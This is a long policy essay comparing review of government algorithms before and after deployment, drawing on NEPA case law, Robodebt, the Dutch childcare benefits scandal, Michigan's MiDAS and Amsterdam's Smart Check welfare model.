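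Soon after launch, the city can no longer get its $600,000 back. Stopping would give up the $900,000 in savings and cost perhaps another $200,000 to rebuild the old way of choosing cases, so stopping now makes sense only if the harm is worth more than $1.1 million. That threshold is $800,000 higher than before launch because it reflects the money already spent and the cost of going back. The reviewer therefore has to prove nearly four times as much harm, even though the model has not improved.

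The $600,000 is a sunk cost, meaning that no later decision can recover it, and the usual advice is to ignore it. An official who follows that advice is acting rationally but may still keep a model that the city should never have bought. Many people don't ignore sunk costs, and keep paying for a bad project because they have already spent so much on it, which makes the reviewer's job even harder.

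Going back to the old method also tends to get harder over time. After a month, the investigators who used to choose cases from tip-offs still work in the office and could do so again. After a year, some have left, and the new staff know only the ranked list. The finance department has budgeted for the expected $300,000 a year and promised it to another service, so whoever stops the model must also replace that money. The head of the office may be the person who decides whether to accept the reviewer's finding, and she has already told a newspaper that the model works, so accepting the finding would mean admitting that she was wrong.

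Once the model is in use, the burden of proof also shifts from the city, which had to justify adopting it, to the reviewer, who has to rely on records the city holds to justify removing it.

Deployment can help the reviewer in one way, by producing evidence of harm. Before launch she could offer only a forecast, which officials can dismiss as speculation. A year later she may be able to name people the office wrongly investigated, and a newspaper may print their stories.

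### Environmental review in the United States

American courts have dealt with the same problem for decades in disputes over ports, roads and oil leases. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires a federal agency to write an environmental impact statement before it builds, funds or approves a project that would significantly affect the environment. NEPA requires this review but gives the reviewer no power to reject the project, so an agency that has fully described the damage may still proceed.

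In *Sierra Club v. Marsh*, Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice, explained why the impact statement has to come first (Breyer, 1989). The case concerned Maine's plan to build a six-berth cargo port on Sears Island, which was uninhabited and lay opposite an existing two-berth terminal. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, said that the impact statement exaggerated the need for the port and neglected less harmful alternatives. After the state published the statement, it also emerged that the port would require clearing 124 acres of wild land instead of 50. The Sierra Club asked the court to halt the work while it considered these objections. The trial judge refused, reasoning that if the state lost, it could still remove the causeway it was building to the island.

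Breyer accepted that the state could remove the causeway but doubted that it would. As the work continued, suppliers, workers, local officials and future customers would become attached to the project, and new businesses on the island might lobby to keep the causeway. He quoted his court's 1983 ruling on oil leases off Massachusetts, which described each step after a decision as a link in "a chain of bureaucratic commitment" that gets harder to undo. On this view, the late statement threatened the island itself, because officials who decide without the facts are more likely to damage it and less likely to reverse their decision later.

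He said that judges should count this risk when they decide whether to halt a project, not that every breach of NEPA should halt one. Two months after his court sent the case back, the trial judge ordered a halt, according to ELR's case summary *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989), and Maine never built the terminal.

Breyer also explained when a late study does less damage. A law protecting land that native Alaskans use for hunting and fishing required a similar study, but it also limited the harm an agency could do. If an agency broke that law by building first, a court could still make it change the project. Under NEPA, a court could normally order only a better statement, and asking officials to read it once a causeway was half built might be "an exercise in futility".

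The same reasoning applies to the welfare model. A regulator that can switch it off loses some influence by arriving in October, because stopping now costs more. A panel that can only advise loses much more, since it must persuade the people who would bear that cost. The lender in the earlier example obeyed a late auditor because it feared the penalty, while the agencies Breyer described faced no comparable penalty. Breyer called his view "the important fact of administrative life" and supported it with other court rulings, but he gave no figures on how often agencies change course before and after they start building.

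In 2025 the Supreme Court made it harder to stop a project because of a weak environmental impact statement. Kavanaugh (2025) wrote the majority opinion in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, which concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. The federal board that approves railways had approved this one after publishing more than 3,600 pages of environmental analysis. An appeals court cancelled the approval, mainly because the board had not adequately considered the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage.

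All eight justices who took part rejected that ruling. Five held that the board did not have to study separate projects and that courts must defer to an agency's reasonable choices about what to study and in how much detail. The other three reasoned more narrowly that the board had no power to refuse the railway on the basis of the drilling, so studying the drilling could not have changed the board's decision.

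The majority also limited the consequences of an inadequate statement. According to the syllabus of the U.S. Supreme Court (2025), a deficient statement does not necessarily cancel the approval unless there is reason to believe that a fuller one might have led the agency to disapprove the project. Agencies must still write the statement before they decide, so the ruling leaves Breyer's rule on timing in place. But construction may now continue more often while an agency repairs its statement, which is what worried him. Bloomberg Law's *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County* predicts that courts will let more projects proceed.

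The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), criticises the majority for barely explaining why the agency should have discretion to decide whether a statement is adequate. If courts treated algorithmic impact assessments the same way, a city could meet the requirement with a fairly thin document. The railway's delay also supports critics of prior review, because the board approved the project in December 2021 and construction had not begun when the Supreme Court ruled in May 2025.

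### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to demand repayment from benefit recipients it believed it had overpaid. The scheme applied one fixed rule rather than predictions from a model trained on past cases, so anyone who understood the rule could have found the flaw before launch.

The software compared the income people had reported each fortnight while on benefits with the yearly income their employers had reported to the tax office. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), it spread the yearly figure evenly over the fortnights of the year. If this average was higher than the income a person had reported for a fortnight, the department asked them to prove that they had not hidden the difference.

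Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year. She loses her job, claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, and truthfully reports no income. Her employer's return gives a total of A$13,000 but does not show when she left. The software averages this to A$500 a fortnight over the whole year and counts A$500 as undeclared income for every fortnight she was on benefits. If she can't find her old payslips, the department demands back the benefits that someone earning A$500 a fortnight would not have received.

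The department had matched tax data for years, but its staff used to investigate the results. Glenn (2017) reports in *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* that the department found about 300,000 possible discrepancies a year and investigated the 20,000 or so that looked riskiest. It could require employers to hand over pay records. Under the new scheme, the department stopped asking employers and left recipients to find the evidence, sometimes from five or six years earlier. It planned about 783,000 interventions in 2016–17, nearly forty times the number of cases it used to investigate in a year.

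In November 2014, before robodebt began, lawyers told the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, that the proposed averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ, a magazine for lawyers. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) recounts that an official at the Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, worried that nobody had tested the proposal with "policy, legal or external stakeholders".

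A committee of Cabinet ministers nevertheless approved the scheme on 25 March 2015. The ministers could have refused it, but the proposal mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that an official had intentionally misled Social Services staff while they were preparing the proposal. Robodebt passed a binding prior review because the reviewers did not know what they were approving.

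The department started a pilot in 2015 and fully automated the scheme in September 2016. By the end of that year the press and public were attacking it. In January 2017 the department paused it to make improvements, so it was evidently possible to stop the software once it was in use.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government and can recommend changes but not order them, reviewed the scheme during the pause. Glenn, then the acting Ombudsman, concluded in April 2017 that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department, but acknowledged that averaging had overstated some people's debts. His eight recommendations included clearer letters that warned people about averaging, more help finding old pay records, better support for vulnerable people, and a full evaluation before the scheme expanded. The department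 accepted all eight and resumed the scheme. Alan Tudge, the minister, tweeted that the Ombudsman's findings showed the "system calculates debt accurately", according to Junkee's *An Independent Report Has Slammed Centrelink's "Deficient" Robo-Debt System*.

Glenn did not recommend outside legal advice on averaging. A royal commission, a public inquiry that the next government set up in 2022, later concluded that his silence had given the scheme a "veneer of legitimacy", The Canberra Times reported. But the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official at Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. According to the Royal Commission, officials sent Glenn the 2014 advice and falsely told him that the scheme had changed since then. The Royal Commission still thought he should have doubted whether averaging was lawful.

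In April 2019 the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) reported "significant progress" on the eight recommendations. The department was getting better at explaining its income averaging, but the averaging was unlawful. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the scheme continued even though a tribunal that hears welfare appeals had rejected averaging in numerous cases.

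The scheme ended because the government received an authoritative answer to a question Glenn had not addressed, which was whether the averaging was lawful. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that aspects of it broke social security law. The government announced in November that it would stop raising debts from averages alone, and the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful late that year. The scheme had continued for about 31 months after the Ombudsman's first report. The Royal Commission judged that if the social services minister had promptly asked for legal advice in early 2017, the scheme would probably have ended then, according to The New Daily (2023).

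By that time the government had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each, Mortgage Business reported. It had collected more than A$750 million of this, according to Canberra Daily. The Albanese Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. Some people went without food, and some took their own lives.

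The government refunded or cancelled the debts that relied on averaging, and in 2022 it paid about A$112 million under the first settlement of a class action. The Federal Court approved another A$475 million, plus legal and administrative costs, on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people have registered for a share, an average of A$3,800 each, and that the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion in all. People who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028 for their money.

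Robodebt fits much of the account of how commitment to a system grows. Ministers had adopted it as a budget measure, and the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* records that the Royal Commission was dismayed at how far officials went to help ministers find savings. Returning to the old procedure would have meant doing about 20,000 investigations a year instead of hundreds of thousands. By 2017, admitting that income averaging was unlawful would also have called into question every debt that relied on it.

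Commitment to a running system cannot explain why an official misled colleagues in 2015, before launch. The Ombudsman never told the department to stop, so the case does not show what it would have done if he had. The tribunal decisions are better evidence that the scheme was hard to stop, because the department kept averaging other people's incomes after tribunal members had found the central fault.

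### Systems that agencies withdrew

Public agencies have withdrawn other systems after launch, under several kinds of pressure.

| System | What it did | What came before the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| SyRI, Netherlands | Linked government records to flag possible welfare and tax fraud | A court ruled in February 2020 that the law behind it breached the right to private life |
| Visa screening tool, UK | Sorted applicants into red, amber and green, partly by nationality | Campaigners sued, and the Home Office dropped it in August 2020 before a ruling |
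| Exam grading model, England | Adjusted teachers' grades after the pandemic cancelled exams | Students protested, and the government abandoned the results after four days in August 2020 |
| Operation LASER, Los Angeles | Used points to list people whom police thought likely to commit violent crime | The police inspector general criticised the list in March 2019, and the department ended the programme in April |
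| Child welfare screening tool, Oregon | Scored reports of child neglect to help decide which to investigate | The Associated Press reported on a similar tool in Pennsylvania in 2022, and Oregon dropped its own weeks later |

These cases show that a system can sometimes be stopped once it is running. The exam model was withdrawn fastest, and it had few of the conditions that kept Robodebt going. Hundreds of thousands of students saw their results on the same morning, the teachers' original grades were ready to replace the model's, and no department was relying on the model for savings. Oregon could also return to its earlier process fairly easily, because staff had still been deciding which reports to investigate. Amsterdam halted its welfare-fraud model during a pilot, before much depended on it.

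The Los Angeles and Oregon cases also show that a critic without the power to give orders can sometimes get a system stopped. In Los Angeles, though, the inspector general reported to a civilian commission that sets police policy, so the department had reason to take the audit seriously.

Most of the withdrawals came late. The Home Office had used its visa tool for about five years, and the Los Angeles police had started LASER in 2011. A list of withdrawals is weak evidence of how often later review works, because systems that agencies kept despite criticism attract less attention. A stop may also be temporary. *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (The Point, 2026) reports that the Australian government restarted another set of welfare penalties in October 2026, including payment cancellations, although welfare groups warned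 that the legal concerns remained unresolved.

### Permission that expires

A law can use a sunset clause to create the expiring permit described earlier. The clause ends a permission on a fixed date unless someone renews it. Under such a clause, the city could launch the welfare model in January without waiting for a review, but would have to switch it off at the end of December unless the council voted to keep it. San Francisco's one-year rule for police devices has no sunset clause.

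The clause can discourage the city from spending so much, because everyone knows the date in advance, but it cannot recover money already spent. The city has a reason to rent the model for a year instead of buying it, and to keep a few investigators choosing cases the old way. Those investigators would also provide a comparison when the council decides on renewal. The finance department has less reason to promise later years' savings to another service. Renting the model and keeping part of the old procedure would both reduce the reviewer's extra burden of $800,000.

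A sunset clause does not protect the people the system affects during its first term, though a six-month term would expose half as many applicants to the biased model as a twelve-month term.

Legislators may also renew a law without examining it closely. The US Congress put an expiry date on section 215 of the 2001 Patriot Act, which let the government demand business records, and then renewed the section several times. In 2013 newspapers revealed that the National Security Agency was using it to collect records of millions of Americans' phone calls. When the section next expired, in June 2015, Congress let it lapse briefly and then restored it in a law that ended the bulk collection. The deadline gave critics a chance to force a change, but only after the press had revealed how the section was being used. A council that wants a careful review should therefore require an independent evaluation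 before the renewal vote.

Ministers approved Robodebt in March 2015. If that approval had expired after two years, they would have had to vote again in March 2017, while the scheme was paused and under heavy criticism. *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends that new proposals include any legal advice on whether they require a change in the law. If that rule had applied to the renewal vote, ministers would have had a good chance of learning about the 2014 legal advice, though the officials who had hidden it once might have tried to hide it again.

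The main practical danger is that by the time the permission expires, nobody in the office remembers how to choose cases without the model. Councillors may then renew a bad model because the alternative is no fraud checks at all, and a series of three-month extensions would keep it running much as an indefinite permit would. The law can reduce this risk by requiring the office to keep a fallback procedure and by specifying what happens to investigations still open when the permission ends.

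Useful systems can also lapse through neglect. The model that finds families eligible for food aid would shut down if a busy council forgot to vote to renew it. A notice to the council three months before the expiry date could help prevent this and would cost almost nothing.

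## Who finds and repairs the errors?

Switching off a faulty system prevents further harm but does not help the people it has already harmed. Someone still has to do the work of correction, which means finding those people, reversing the decisions, paying compensation and fixing the fault. Under prior review, the deployer and the reviewer look for faults before the system affects anyone. Under later review, much of the search falls to the people affected by its errors, who usually know least about the system.

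### One wrongly flagged applicant

Suppose the city's welfare-fraud model gives a high score to an office cleaner who was born abroad and moved three times last year. Her application is honest. An investigator freezes her payments, notices that a letter from her landlord is missing, and concludes that she lied about her rent.

She can't challenge the score unless she knows there was one. If the office writes only that it is checking her claim, she may assume that a neighbour reported her. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems*, therefore recommend that agencies tell people when an automated process has contributed to a decision. They also want agencies to tell the public before adopting such a system, so that critics can challenge it before it affects many people.

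She must also suspect a mistake. Official forms are confusing, and she may think she filled hers in wrongly. Some people in her position will pay what the office demands without questioning it.

If she does ask for reasons, the office may have none to give, because the investigator saw only a score. The supplier may call its formula a trade secret. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, mention an Australian who could not find out how software had calculated a rent subsidy, because another company owned the system.

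She then has to take time off work to appeal, and she probably needs a lawyer. Landau and colleagues point out that people on low incomes find it especially hard to contest a benefits decision, and that free legal services can help few of them.

Suppose she finds the landlord's letter and wins her appeal. The appeal body had to decide only what her rent was, so nobody asked why the model gave her a high score. The office releases the frozen payments, but she has already paid late fees and borrowed from her sister, and she may have to sue to recover those costs. The model will keep giving high scores to people like her unless someone connects her case with others and has the authority to change the model.

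Even moderate losses at each stage compound. If three in ten of the wrongly flagged people who reach each of the five stages, from learning about the system to winning an appeal, drop out there, only about 17 in 100 win. Some will win without ever hearing of the model, as the cleaner could have, but their wins don't change it.

### How many people appeal, and how many win

In some programs, few people contest official decisions, even when their chances are good. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of US public health insurance for older people, patients and doctors appealed about 12% of refusals to authorise treatment in 2023, according to KFF, a health research group. Insurers fully or partly reversed about 82% of the appealed refusals, so appeals changed slightly under 10% of all refusals. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the refusals that nobody appealed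 were not necessarily wrong.

People appeal more often when they have help. The Dutch government runs a compensation scheme for parents it wrongly pursued over childcare benefits, and gives them a personal case handler and free legal aid. The Dutch finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen september-december 2025 (22e VGR)* (2026), states that 17% of parents objected to their assessment in the year to mid-2025, down from 24% the year before. Of the objections formally decided, officials upheld 21% in full and 16% in part.

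Neither figure comes from a predictive system, and the Dutch parents already knew that the state had mistreated many people like them. Someone who hasn't been told that a fraud model flagged her is probably less likely to appeal than people in either group.

### Why appeals miss a pattern

Appeals can hide a bias even when people use them. Suppose 9,000 of the city's 10,000 applicants are honest, including 1,000 who were born abroad. At the error rates given earlier, the model sends 90 of the honest applicants born abroad to an investigator, and 240 of those born in the country. If one in ten complains, the office receives 9 complaints from people born abroad and 24 from people born in the country, even though the error rate is three times as high for those born abroad.

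An official who reads all 33 complaints will find that most come from people born in the country, and may conclude that the model does not disadvantage people born abroad. She can discover the threefold gap only by dividing each group's complaints by its number of honest applicants, which no complaint contains. If people born abroad are more afraid to complain, the gap is even harder to see.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

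Such a pattern can take a long time to find, as it did in the Netherlands. Since 2005 the Dutch state has paid part of working parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for those on low incomes. The tax office, which administers the benefit, pays in advance, works out the exact entitlement later and reclaims any excess.

In 2013 the tax office began using a model to score applications for the risk that they were inaccurate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), which draws on investigations by the Dutch data protection regulator and parliament, describes the model. The developers compared past applications that officials had marked correct or incorrect, and chose several dozen risk factors. An application earned points for each factor it matched, and the total was its risk score. The tax office approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to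 an official, who could not see what had raised the score. The tax office also immediately suspended payments to the parents whose applications it sent for review.

One factor was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants without Dutch citizenship received higher scores. The government told Amnesty that considering citizenship did not mean using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty replied that a model that adds points for lacking Dutch citizenship scores people by nationality, even if it treats all foreign nationalities alike.

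Officials also chose whom to investigate by nationality without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality.

A high score did so much damage because of how the tax office then treated parents. If a parent had forgotten a signature or paid her own share of the childcare costs late, the office could reclaim everything it had paid her, often tens of thousands of euros. If officials had labelled her a fraudster and she owed more than €3,000, they assumed intent or gross negligence without checking and refused to let her repay in instalments. Poorer parents had received more in benefits, so they owed more. The office also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to keep reclaiming. Families lost their homes, and some parents divorced or became ill.

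Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. The tax office frequently refused to show them their files and took two years to deal with complaints. Many who went to court lost, because the Raad van State, the highest administrative court, accepted that a small error could cost a parent the whole benefit. Dutch News' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) reports a law professor's objection that a parent who could not justify €10 should not have to repay €10,000. The court abandoned its strict reading of the law in October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry, Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), concluded that administrative judges had known about the distressing cases and ignored them.

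### Seven years to confirm one risk factor

People outside the tax office noticed the pattern because they dealt with many parents at once. Dutch News (2019) reported that a daycare centre in Almere realised half its parents had lost the benefit and almost all of them had foreign backgrounds. A childminding agency in Eindhoven learned that a tax official was keeping records on parents with two nationalities. Both went to the data protection regulator, which opened an investigation.

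| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | The tax office starts using the risk model |
| 2016–17 | Four advisory bodies warn that the benefits system can quickly put people in serious financial trouble |
| August 2017 | The National Ombudsman criticises the harsh treatment of 232 families |
| 2018 | The scandal becomes widely known |
| July 2020 | The regulator confirms that the model used nationality |
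| January 2021 | The government resigns |
| End of 2025 | Officials finish almost all the main compensation assessments |
| End of 2027 | Government's target for offering compensation for further losses |

The regulator's chairman said in 2020 that "the whole system was set up and used in a discriminatory manner" (Associated Press, 2020). Confirming this took about seven years, although citizenship had been on the model's list of risk factors from the start. A reviewer could have found it there in an afternoon in 2013, but Amnesty found that the tax office had not assessed the risks to human rights before using the model. A prior review of the software alone would have prevented only part of the harm, because removing the citizenship factor would not have changed the rule under which a parent could lose everything over a missing signature.

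The tax office also kept a separate fraud blacklist of 270,000 people. Techzine's *AP fines Dutch tax administration for 'unprecedented' GDPR violation* explains that the office did not tell people they were on the list and usually refused them payment plans. Because they did not know about the label, they could not contest it. Many were wrongly listed, some for more than six years, and the regulator fined the office €3.7 million, according to Associated Press' *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). The regulator had already fined the office €2.75 million over how it processed childcare applicants' nationality.

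### Repairing the damage in 2026

The number of families the tax office wronged is still unclear. By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied for compensation and officials had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, according to the ministry. They had also identified 122,715 children who might qualify for payments. These figures cover the whole scandal, including parents whom officials selected without the model. Amnesty calls the model a small but important part of the scandal.

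The number of recognised victims may also be much too high. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that the newspaper NRC found at least 20,000 parents who were not victims but received €30,000 or more. NRC based this on internal documents and seven people close to the assessments. Senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings about the problem, and the extra cases delayed help for real victims. The government will not reclaim the money, which totals at least €600 million.

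Officials also made the opposite mistake. They failed to recognise about 14,740 parents as victims at a quick first check, and recognised them only after a full assessment. Years after a decision, even an organisation with almost 1,900 full-time staff can struggle to tell who was harmed.

Recognised parents get at least €30,000, and the award includes €500 for each half-year that their problems lasted. Awards average about €40,400 and total roughly €1.8 billion. The government has budgeted €11.3 billion for the recovery operation from 2020 to 2028, which also covers further losses, cancelled debts, help for children and former partners, and the staff who run it. The regulator's two fines total €6.45 million, less than a thousandth of that budget.

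Parents whose losses exceed the standard award are still waiting for further compensation. They can use a government website and get an offer in about a month, or tell their story to a foundation, which takes about three times as long. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that four in five choose the foundation. The foundation settles about 300 cases a month and would need to settle at least 675 to meet the 2027 target.

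The law is also still changing. In October 2026 the government proposed a bill to clarify the steps and deadlines for municipalities and parents (Enneking, 2026, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*). In November a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to one victim's children. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) asked the government about the ruling on behalf of three parliamentary parties. If other children can rely on the ruling, the cost could rise considerably.

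Compensation has not resolved the complaint about discrimination. In 2021, according to Amnesty, the scheme paid nothing for discrimination by the model itself. Parents can take that complaint to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, but by the end of 2025 the benefits office had received only 45 such cases. The institute had ruled on 31 and found unlawful discrimination in 28. Fewer than one in a thousand of the parents who had applied for compensation had received a ruling.

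It is also unclear whether the government has fixed the fault for others. In 2024 the regulator said that "very little has changed" and that agencies still widely used discriminatory algorithms, according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). A year later the regulator raised serious doubts about more than 50 of the tax office's algorithms. According to Bits of Freedom's *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025), the tax office objected that the regulator had only questioned whether they were lawful.

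### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Michigan corrected its system sooner, but the system was wrong far more often. From October 2013, the state's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS, which applied fixed rules to compare claims with employers' records. When they differed, it sent the claimant an online questionnaire, often to an account she had stopped checking once she found work. If she did not reply, MiDAS could declare her guilty of fraud. The agency then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times that amount, and could take the money from her wages and tax refunds.

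The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in August 2015. It rechecked about 22,000 of them and found that 93% were wrong. A fuller review found that 85% of about 40,000 automated findings were wrong, as were 44% of about 22,600 findings in which an employee had taken part. The agency had falsely accused around 40,000 people. Staff involvement roughly halved the error rate but left it very high, which is consistent with research on human oversight.

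People can wait much longer for compensation than for a system to be switched off. The state refunded about $21 million. Claimants also sued for damages in 2015, and the state argued that they had waited too long. In 2022 it agreed to pay another $20 million, seven years after the agency had stopped the automated findings.

### How fast correction has to be

A prior review also delays the benefits of a sound system, so its value depends on how quickly a city would otherwise correct a fault. Suppose a city could spend three months reviewing a new benefits system before launch. The system has a 20% chance of having a serious fault, and the review would catch half of such faults. A fault causes 400 wrongful decisions a month until someone corrects it. A sound system makes 300 good decisions a month that the office would otherwise miss, such as finding families who qualify for food aid.

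Suppose a wrongful decision is exactly as bad as a missed good one, and the city repairs any fault the review finds before launch. If correction would otherwise take *T* months, the review prevents 20% × 1/2 × 400 × *T* = 40*T* wrongful decisions on average. Because of the delay, the city misses 80% × 3 × 300 = 720 good decisions.

| Time to correct a fault | Wrongful decisions avoided | Good decisions lost to delay |
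|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 240 | 720 |
| 18 months | 720 | 720 |
| 22 months, as in Michigan | 880 | 720 |
| 7 years, as in the Netherlands | 3,360 | 720 |

The two sides are equal if the city takes 18 months to correct faults. If it can correct them in six months, it should launch first and review later. If it would take as long as the Dutch regulator took to confirm the role of nationality, prior review is much better. In the last two rows, only the lengths of time come from Michigan and the Netherlands, and the other numbers are invented.

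The break-even point falls from 18 months to nine if wrongly cutting off a family is twice as bad as failing to find one that qualifies for aid. It also falls to nine months if the review is shortened to six weeks and still catches half of the faults. If the city later compensates for half of the harm from each wrongful decision, it has 36 months to correct a fault before prior review becomes the better choice.

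A legislature that wants to replace review before deployment with review after it should therefore ask how quickly the agency has corrected past faults. If nobody has measured that, six months is probably too optimistic an estimate for correcting a fault that affects a group, since no single complaint will reveal it.

### What later review needs

A reviewer who arrives after launch can find a fault only if the office kept the right records. Cobbe and colleagues call a system reviewable if its records let someone reconstruct how it reached a decision and how the whole process worked. They take the idea from English administrative law, in which judges examine how an official reached a decision as well as the result. Most research on accountability tries to explain the model, but problems often start outside it, for example when an office uses the model for the wrong purpose or relies on a false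 assumption. The records should therefore begin when the office decides to buy a system and continue through training, testing, individual decisions and their effects.

For the welfare model, the office would need at least these records:

| Record | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|
| The reasons for buying the model, and its test results | Check whether the office uses it for the purpose it was tested for |
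| Each score, the data behind it, and what the investigator did | Tell whether the model or the investigator made the mistake |
| Every version of the model | Run an old application again and get the same score |
| The result of each investigation and appeal, by group | Compare how often honest applicants in each group come under investigation |

Landau and colleagues consider the third of these essential, because an update can otherwise erase the version that scored the cleaner. They also propose that agencies' purchase contracts bar contractors from using trade secrecy to block a challenge.

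Offices often fail to keep such records even though they aren't trying to hide anything. Cobbe and colleagues call this unwitting opacity, which occurs when the staff who choose and run a system don't realise that a reviewer will later need to know why they chose it. Recording everything doesn't solve the problem, because it creates privacy risks and an office can bury the one useful document among thousands.

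Data on group membership are the hardest to handle. To check whether the model is unfair to people born abroad, a reviewer needs to know where applicants were born. But the Dutch regulator fined the tax office partly because it had kept data on dual nationality that it should have deleted, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*. A city could let a statistics office hold the birthplace data and match them to the results, so that investigators never see where anyone was born.

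Outsiders need access too, because an office has little reason to look for its own faults. Amnesty proposes a public register of government algorithms and an oversight body that can inspect training data, take complaints and impose penalties. Dutch parents might have learned from a register that a model existed, and the oversight body could have checked the model's risk factors without waiting for a daycare centre to notice who was losing benefits.

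The office has to start keeping these records before launch because it cannot later recover a score it did not save. A law that moves review to after deployment therefore still needs at least one binding rule that applies before deployment.

### Errors that no prior review could see

Supporters of later review point out that many errors concern one person, and a reviewer cannot find them before launch because they do not exist yet. The tax records may confuse the cleaner with someone of the same name, or an investigator may misread her score. Landau and colleagues add that a tool that estimates probabilities will be wrong about some people even when nobody makes a mistake. Colorado's new law, which lets people correct their data and get human review, is aimed at errors like these.

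The errors that remain after prior review can also outnumber the ones it prevents. Each year, the biased welfare model wrongly sends 330 of 9,000 honest applicants to an investigator. Suppose a prior review finds the bias, and the developer lowers the error rate for people born abroad to the rate for everyone else, 30 in every 1,000. The model still wrongly sends 270 honest applicants to an investigator, 60 fewer than before, and they need a quick way to clear their names.

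A city that keeps prior review therefore needs a way to correct errors after deployment as well. Appeals can also help reveal faults that affect whole groups, if someone examines the appeals together. Landau and colleagues recommend that agencies track how many people challenge a system's decisions and why, because a high rate may mean the system should be redesigned or withdrawn. In the welfare office, someone outside the fraud team could receive every complaint each month, along with the number of applicants in each group whom the model had scored and investigators had cleared.

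## What can a review find before deployment?

Some faults, such as the Dutch tax office's citizenship factor, are easy to see before launch. Others, such as a mix-up between two applicants' records, arise only in use. Many fall in between, and whether a review finds them depends on how the reviewer tests the system and on which people.

### Faults a reviewer can find early

A missing legal basis takes no data to find. Lawyers had told the Australian government that income averaging was unlawful before Robodebt began.

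A reviewer can also question the target variable, which is what a model learns to predict. It often stands in for something the deployer can't measure. The city's welfare model predicts whether past investigators marked a case "fraud". If they treated a missing letter as fraud in one neighbourhood and as a slip in another, the model learns to do the same. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) warns that predictive models are very sensitive to the exact task, and that some have failed because their developers trained them for a slightly different one. The health algorithm that used patients' costs to measure illness had this kind of fault, which a careful reader of its description could have pointed out.

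Unequal error rates take more work to find. The usual method is to hold back some old cases during training and compare the model's predictions with the actual outcomes. Wang and colleagues explain that this suits predictive systems because each has one defined task and a known set of inputs, so different testers can repeat the test and get the same answer.

Reviewers can test a model on past cases before deployment, but those cases may not represent the people the model will score. A welfare office knows the truth only about applicants it investigated, and it investigated them because something looked wrong. A test on those records is weak evidence of how the model will treat the thousands of people nobody checked.

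### Faults that appear in use

The population can change after the test. If a factory closes, for example, gaps in employment that used to be rare may become common among applicants. Gillis and colleagues make the same point about lending, where the number of risky loans depends on who applies and the economy as well as the model.

Staff may rely on the scores too much. Green's proposed test with closed cases can give an early warning, but investigators who know they are in a test and have no families waiting may read the files more carefully than they normally would.

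The system's decisions can also distort the evidence about it. If the welfare model gives high scores to one neighbourhood, investigators look there more often and find more fraud, while fraud elsewhere goes unrecorded. When the city retrains the model on those results, the neighbourhood's scores rise again. No test on cases from before deployment can measure this feedback loop, because the model had not yet influenced which cases investigators chose.

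### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam did much of what supporters of prior review ask for. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation, a task caseworkers had been doing by hand. More than half of the investigations found no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), from a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find mistakes in a larger share of their applications, and save €2.4 million a year.

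The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, and left out gender, nationality and age. The developers chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for further checks. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's own entry in the public Algorithm Register, one employee then decided whether the application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the final decision.

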